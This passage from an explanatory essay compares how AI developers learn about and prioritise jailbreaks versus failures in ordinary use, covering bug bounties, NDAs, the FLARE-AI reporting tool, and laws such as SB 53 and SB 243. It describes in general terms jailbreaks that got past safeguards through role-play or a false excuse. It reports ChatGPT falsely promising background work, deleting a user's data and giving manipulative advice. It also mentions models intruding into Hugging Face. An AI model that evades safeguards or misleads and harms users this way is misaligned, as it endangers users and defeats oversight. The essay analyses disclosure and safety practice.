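Later tests of language models partly support this. Role-play, which takes no mathematics, was among the most effective kinds of jailbreak in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. But some developers have made their models much harder to jailbreak. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for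 less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. These results come from researchers rather than observations of criminals, and a model that withstands one test may fail another. Amazon researchers had allegedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards about a month earlier.

Ordinary users can also use a simple method, such as Adam's false excuse, while one that takes substantial resources mainly matters to people worried about determined criminals.

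### Searching real conversations

Developers can also look for failures that have already happened. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse. A reasoning model then checks whether ChatGPT did anything that might explain the change, and other steps group similar problems. Conversations where the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

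The method avoids some of the problems with red-team instructions because nobody has to tell the reasoning model which failures to look for. In one case, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote spreadsheet code that deleted a user's data. It also gave someone increasingly manipulative advice on how to make a girl cry. These failures happened in normal use, and most would be strange goals for a red team.

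OpenAI searches only conversations from users whose settings let it use their chats to improve its models. People who leave that setting on may still not expect a search for signs of distress. The reasoning model quotes their words as evidence, which staff may then read. Turning the setting off before talking about suicide gives someone more privacy, but it also means the search will miss that conversation.

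A more serious weakness is that harmful conversations can feel good, as the thumbs-up ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest. A person with mania may become more cheerful as a chatbot praises a disastrous plan, and Dana was probably relieved to leave the choir. Some people stop writing after a bad reply. The search can also miss harm to anyone outside the conversation. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", it did find ChatGPT polishing a message that may have been part of a romance scam, but only because the message described the writer as distressed.

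Even with twice the rate of violations, conversations with worsening moods may contain only a small share of all violations. If, hypothetically, moods worsened in 10% of conversations, those conversations would contain about 18% of violations (0.1 × 2 ÷ (0.1 × 2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.18), and searching only them would miss the other 82%. OpenAI has not published the share of conversations with worsening moods, or how often conversations with or without them contained a violation. The method is good for discovering unfamiliar problems, but it can't supply the failure rate needed to calculate expected harm.

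### The case for attacking

Real conversations are a poor place to look for rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, someone who reads 100,000 at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none, yet a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. A red team can test the situations where it expects trouble, and it can do so before release, so the developer can find failures before they hurt users. For biological weapons there is no good alternative to red teaming, because a developer can't wait to find the first successful attack in its records.

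Attacks can also expose weaknesses that ordinary users will meet later. Schoene's experiment with self-harm advice appeared in July 2025, about three months after Adam died. A similar test a year earlier might have shown OpenAI how easy it was to get round ChatGPT's safeguards.

This benefit depends on the weakness and on how the developer fixes it. Everyone benefits if the developer teaches the model to be careful whenever a user may be suicidal. Teaching it to recognise the wording of known jailbreaks improves its score but doesn't make Viktoria any safer, because she never used such wording. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that some models may do well under attack by rejecting anything that looks like a jailbreak, even harmless requests. Passing an attack test also doesn't show that a model is safe in ordinary use, as Chia and colleagues' altered Llama model demonstrated.

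Testers who find a jailbreak can check whether it matters to ordinary users by simplifying it until the model refuses again. If one plausible sentence about writing a story is still enough, people who have never heard of jailbreaking will find it too.

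## Which flaws are reported, paid for and fixed first

Companies also learn about failures from outside researchers, clinicians and users, and company rules on which reports to accept affect what gets fixed. If those rules allow reports of jailbreaks but exclude reports of failures in ordinary use, that would support the premise that companies currently rank ordinary-use failures lower.

Two invented reports make the rules easier to compare. Leila, a biologist, finds a universal jailbreak that gets several companies' models to answer dangerous questions about biology. Marcus, a bereavement counsellor, notices that a chatbot tells some of his clients that their friends can't understand their loss, then helps them turn down invitations. He runs 500 test conversations posing as a recently widowed user, never asking for anything forbidden, and finds the pattern in ten of them.

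### Where each report can go

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It mainly covers AI agents that leak data or take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's own confidential information, and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are outside its scope, so Leila can't use it. Marcus's finding doesn't fit the main categories, but OpenAI says it may reward other flaws case by case if they open "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". He could earn up to $7,500 if the problem were severe and consistently reproducible and he gave clear advice on fixing it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

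Leila could earn more by finding a jailbreak. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for biology jailbreaks into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. She would have to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and defeat a biosafety challenge that OpenAI set in advance. A partial success might earn her a smaller reward.

Google's AI bounty would reject reports of both jailbreaks and failures in ordinary use. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs anyone with a "content-based" safety concern to the feedback buttons in Google's products, because the buttons record details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google also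 told researchers a bounty for vulnerabilities is not "the right format" for such problems. The top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a major product such as Search.

Google's reasoning applies fairly well to Marcus's problem, because whether a remark about someone's friends is harmful depends on the rest of the conversation. But users can't report a pattern that appears in ten conversations out of 500 with a button attached to one reply. They also may not press the button, because they often like the replies that harm them.

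*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes Anthropic's two channels for jailbreaks. One pays a bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and requires an application and an NDA. The other, which Anthropic set up after the US government's intervention over Fable 5, accepts cyber jailbreaks of that model from anyone. It pays nothing, but researchers don't sign an NDA and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Leila could apply to the weapons bounty, but neither channel covers Marcus's finding.

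| Programme | Leila's jailbreak | Marcus's pattern | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Excluded | Possible, case by case | $7,500 |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Accepted, with an application and NDA | Excluded | $50,000 |
| Google AI bounty | Excluded | Excluded | $20,000, for security attacks |
| Anthropic weapons bounty | Accepted, with an application and NDA | Excluded | Varies |
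| Anthropic cyber channel | Excluded | Excluded | None |

Leila does better than Marcus, which supports the premise. But if her jailbreak made models write convincing scams instead, none of these programmes would clearly cover it, and she would be in much the same position as Marcus. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Companies therefore favour ordinary security breaches and the few kinds of jailbreak that could contribute to a catastrophe, rather than jailbreaks in general. Someone who thinks rare catastrophes matter most would call this the right order.

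The difference in rewards is weak evidence of how companies rank harm. A universal jailbreak may take an expert months to find, and a dishonest finder could sell it to criminals, so a company may have to pay a lot to be told about it first. Nobody else would pay for Marcus's finding, so OpenAI has less need to offer a reward for it.

### Proof and remedies

The Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of attacks that hijack someone's AI agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. That rule doesn't apply to Marcus's report, but the top reward requires a consistently reproducible problem, and the pattern he reported appeared in only 2% of conversations.

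A failure that appears in 2% of conversations can still matter. If 10,000 grieving people had conversations like these, about 200 of them would encounter the failure. Marcus's test was large enough to show that it wasn't a fluke, since ten failures in 500 suggest a true rate of roughly 1% to 4%. But if someone at OpenAI checked his report by running ten more conversations, they would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). Demanding a high success rate makes little sense for jailbreaks either, since an attacker can keep trying.

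A better report would give the failure rate. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report for all kinds of flaw, which would identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw and list the policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommend adding statistics on how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. The company could then multiply Marcus's 2% by the number of grieving users, which only it can estimate, to work out how many people are likely to encounter the problem.

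OpenAI's demand for "discrete" remedies is harder to meet. Marcus can't name a sentence to block, because helping a widow decline an invitation is often kind. He could suggest that the chatbot ask about friends when a bereaved user keeps turning them down, and give OpenAI his conversations as a test. That might be specific enough. Gradual problems can have fairly concrete remedies, such as the short notes OpenAI uses to carry warning signs from one chat to the next. But the requirement still favours problems with an obvious fix over those that need a change in the chatbot's general manner.

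### Complaints about jailbreak reporting

Jailbreak researchers Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave complain that many AI companies offer no official way to report a jailbreak, that the available programmes impose sweeping NDAs, and that companies grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished rules. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose tests showed how cheaply some leading models could be jailbroken.

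In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the company's model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's experience with one company, but it is alarming because other developers pay for reports on this kind of subject.

The NDAs can also make it harder to warn other companies about a jailbreak that works on their models too. Anthropic's weapons bounty forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", elsewhere without its consent, and OpenAI's NDA covers all findings. If Leila reported her jailbreak to OpenAI, it would be unclear whether she could warn Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public.

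They want NDAs to cover the full prompts and harmful outputs but to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. NDAs should also allow researchers to tell governments and other affected companies. Developers should publish their grading rules, let an independent expert hear appeals, keep their programmes open all year and share data on jailbreaks with one another. OpenAI already met part of this in July, when it announced that its biology bounty would take applications continuously.

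For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company at once and give the companies a limited time to fix the flaw before the researcher publishes. It would also pay researchers from a fund that the companies support. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988.

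Researchers who find jailbreaks would benefit from paid programmes and public credit, so the authors stand to gain from these proposals. Their criticism of the NDAs is still persuasive, because they quote the terms and because software security researchers made a similar bargain with companies decades ago.

One of their explanations applies at least as well to Marcus. They cite legal scholars who warn that developers may avoid documenting risks because the records could later help someone prove negligence. Dozens of families are already suing over chatbot conversations. If Marcus reported his pattern and a client later came to harm, his email would be useful evidence that the company knew. A company's lawyers might be even warier of his report than of Leila's. This is a reason to suspect that companies avoid such reports, but it doesn't show that they do.

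Outside pressure can overcome that reluctance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this pressure explains why Anthropic's cyber channel is more open than its weapons bounty. Similarly, OpenAI announced its parental controls after the Raines sued.

### A single form for every flaw

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues also called for broadly scoped disclosure programmes, legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a better system for sharing reports. Longpre and Appel mention bad mental health advice among the harms outside researchers could help fix, and recommend extending bounties beyond security. Their proposal would therefore cover Marcus.

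Several of the same people have since built a tool based on these ideas. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) first surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. The shortest form had seven fields and the longest 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

Four of the 12 belonged to AI developers. Three of those, run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepted only reports of vulnerabilities. The fourth, OpenAI's form for reporting content, accepted reports of safety incidents, so Marcus could use it if one of his clients had been hurt. But it was the only one of the four that offered neither coordination with other organisations nor public disclosure. This is some of the most direct support for the premise, although the survey probably predates OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's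 cyber channel.

FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, FLARE-AI refers the person to the appropriate authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Leila would answer no to the first and yes to the second, then get questions about malicious use. If Marcus had seen the pattern only in his tests, he would probably answer no to both, and FLARE-AI would treat his finding as a hazard, meaning a set of conditions that could lead to harm. Leila and Marcus would each fill in at least six fields, then choose which developers, security agencies and databases should receive the report.

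The design is promising because Marcus doesn't have to present his finding as an attack, but it may still fit security problems better. The list of flaws comes from OWASP, a software security organisation, and the team consulted 49 experts from AI companies, universities, security bodies and similar groups, but none from a mental health organisation. The list of harms comes from a project with a broader focus, which should help.

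FLARE-AI also can't make anyone act on a report. When it launched in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Longpre, Zhu and colleagues have tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. If it does lead to more reports, companies will have more to sort through and will still decide which to handle first.

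### When secrecy protects people

If Leila posted her jailbreak online, anyone could use it until the companies fixed it, and the people at risk from a biological attack could do little to protect themselves. If Marcus published his finding, a widow could watch for the pattern and her relatives or counsellor could ask about it, while an attacker would gain almost nothing. Keeping a flaw secret until companies fix it therefore protects the public in Leila's case but leaves people exposed in Marcus's.

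If 200 people a week encounter Marcus's pattern and OpenAI needs 60 days to fix it, about 1,700 people will encounter it before the fix. If publishing early let one in 20 of them avoid harm, it would protect about 86. The share might be much smaller, because people in crisis are among the least likely to read a warning and act on it. Schools and clinicians may be a better audience for the warning.

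This argument is about when to publish, and is no reason to think that ordinary-use failures are more severe. The case for keeping Leila's jailbreak secret depends on how dangerous the jailbreak is.

There are exceptions on both sides. The chemistry student who stumbles on instructions for a poison has found an ordinary-use failure, but publishing it would help poisoners. FLARE-AI's question about bad intent is therefore a better guide to what should be kept secret than whether the finder used a jailbreak. Publishing a one-sentence excuse like Adam Raine's would show parents how weak the safeguard is, but it would also show other teenagers how to get past it. A researcher could report that a simple excuse works without giving the wording or the chatbot's answer.

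Transcripts about suicide need similar care because they are private and may describe methods that a vulnerable reader could copy. Alarming coverage could also discourage people from having conversations that help them. These concerns are a good reason to publish the failure rate without the details, but not to keep the whole pattern secret.

Some jailbreaks are fairly safe to publish. If a jailbreak produces only what a search engine would find, attackers gain little from it. Publicity about a cyber jailbreak may help people who defend computer systems look for the flaws the model can exploit. Even when a jailbreak is very dangerous, a researcher can often say that it exists and which models it affects without revealing how it works.

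Secrecy also makes it harder to test the premise about current practice. Newspapers can print Viktoria's transcripts, but successful reports to the biology bounties remain under NDA. So outsiders know much more about how companies respond to failures in ordinary use than about how they respond to the most dangerous jailbreaks.

### Shared staff and slow fixes

The two kinds of report may go to the same people. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Bug Bounty teams sort submissions to the public programme and can move them between the two bounties. At Google, safety teams handle problems with content, so Marcus's finding would compete for their attention with Leila's jailbreak, but not with a report of a stolen account. Both findings could later need work from the people who train models and design safety tests.

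The fixes are less alike. Google says that content problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this for jailbreaks, because some methods can block a whole class of them given a few examples. Their objection is reasonable in Leila's case but weaker in Marcus's, since there is no telltale wording to block and a clumsy fix could make the chatbot lecture widows who want a quiet evening.

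A company might therefore fix jailbreaks first because it can do so quickly. Suppose a jailbreak does one unit of harm a day and takes two days to fix, while the flaw in grief conversations does ten units a day and takes 60 days. If one team has to fix both, the total harm before the repairs are complete is

jailbreak first: (1 × 2) + (10 × 62) = 622

grief flaw first: (10 × 60) + (1 × 62) = 662

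Fixing the jailbreak first results in less total harm, even though the grief flaw does ten times as much harm each day. In general, the team should start with the flaw whose daily harm is highest relative to the number of days needed to fix it. A company that fixes a jailbreak in two days and leaves a conversational flaw for months therefore doesn't necessarily consider the jailbreak more severe.

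This reasoning doesn't justify putting every jailbreak first. If 200 such jailbreaks arrived each year, fixing them would take 400 days of work and the team would never reach the grief flaw. By the same rule, any jailbreak that takes two days to fix and does less than a third of a unit of harm a day should wait. Giving conversational flaws their own staff would be safer unless the company can judge harm that precisely.

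It is unclear whether companies work this way. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that neither the public nor policymakers can see how quickly companies respond to jailbreaks. They want their clearinghouse to publish how long each company takes to fix them. To test the premise, it would also need to publish the same figures for failures in ordinary use.

### What companies must tell governments

Companies choose the scope of their bounties, but the law can oblige them to report some failures. Three laws are especially relevant.

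| Law | What companies must report | Timing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Within 2 to 15 days | Main high-risk rules delayed until December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
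| California's SB 243 | Crisis referrals and suicide-prevention protocols | Once a year | In force, with reports due from July 2027 |

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The certification company AI CERTs lists the deadlines in the draft guidance as two days for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious outcomes. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the requirement was to apply from August 2026. But an amending law has since postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 can have little practical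 effect until those rules apply.

Even after that, it may not cover Marcus's pattern. The Act lists uses such as hiring and policing as high-risk, and a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk because someone talks to it about grief. Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, may be more useful. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act counts a death or serious harm to someone's health as a serious incident, whether or not there was an attacker. A developer might therefore have to report a user's suicide if it learned that its model had contributed to it.

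SB 53 is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

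A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

A company wouldn't have to report either hypothetical discovery under this law. Leila's jailbreak hasn't hurt anyone, so the risk hasn't materialised. Marcus's pattern could contribute to 100 suicides and still fall outside the definition, because the deaths would come from 100 separate conversations and wouldn't result from a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. Although the law gives priority to catastrophe, it doesn't necessarily require companies to report jailbreaks.

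A state official said that one serious incident, the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center portal, but the state must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review the public's.

The public also can't obtain the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), although the state will publish its own account of the incidents starting in 2027. The argument for secrecy supports withholding a report about a weapons jailbreak that still works, but it is less convincing years after the flaw has been fixed.

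California may widen these duties. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include more extensive incident reporting, independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. They are not yet law, and the announcement is mainly about models that escape testing environments or help build their successors. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also say that California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Any weakness in SB 53's definitions could therefore affect other states.

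The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) comes much closer to Marcus's concerns. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so ChatGPT may well qualify. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, publish its details and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the state's governor also signed laws in September 2026 to protect children online, which include limits on chatbot sessions.

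From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. This is more open than SB 53 and consistent with the secrecy argument. But the reports may contain only the number of crisis referrals and a description of the operator's protocols, not how often the chatbot gave a harmful reply or how many users were hurt.

A count of referrals is hard to interpret because a rise could mean that more users were in danger or that the chatbot had become better at detecting danger. A chatbot that gave a hotline number and then helped with a farewell note would add as much to the count as one that handled the conversation well. Marcus's pattern might not appear in the count, since a lonely widow who never mentions suicide would not trigger a referral.
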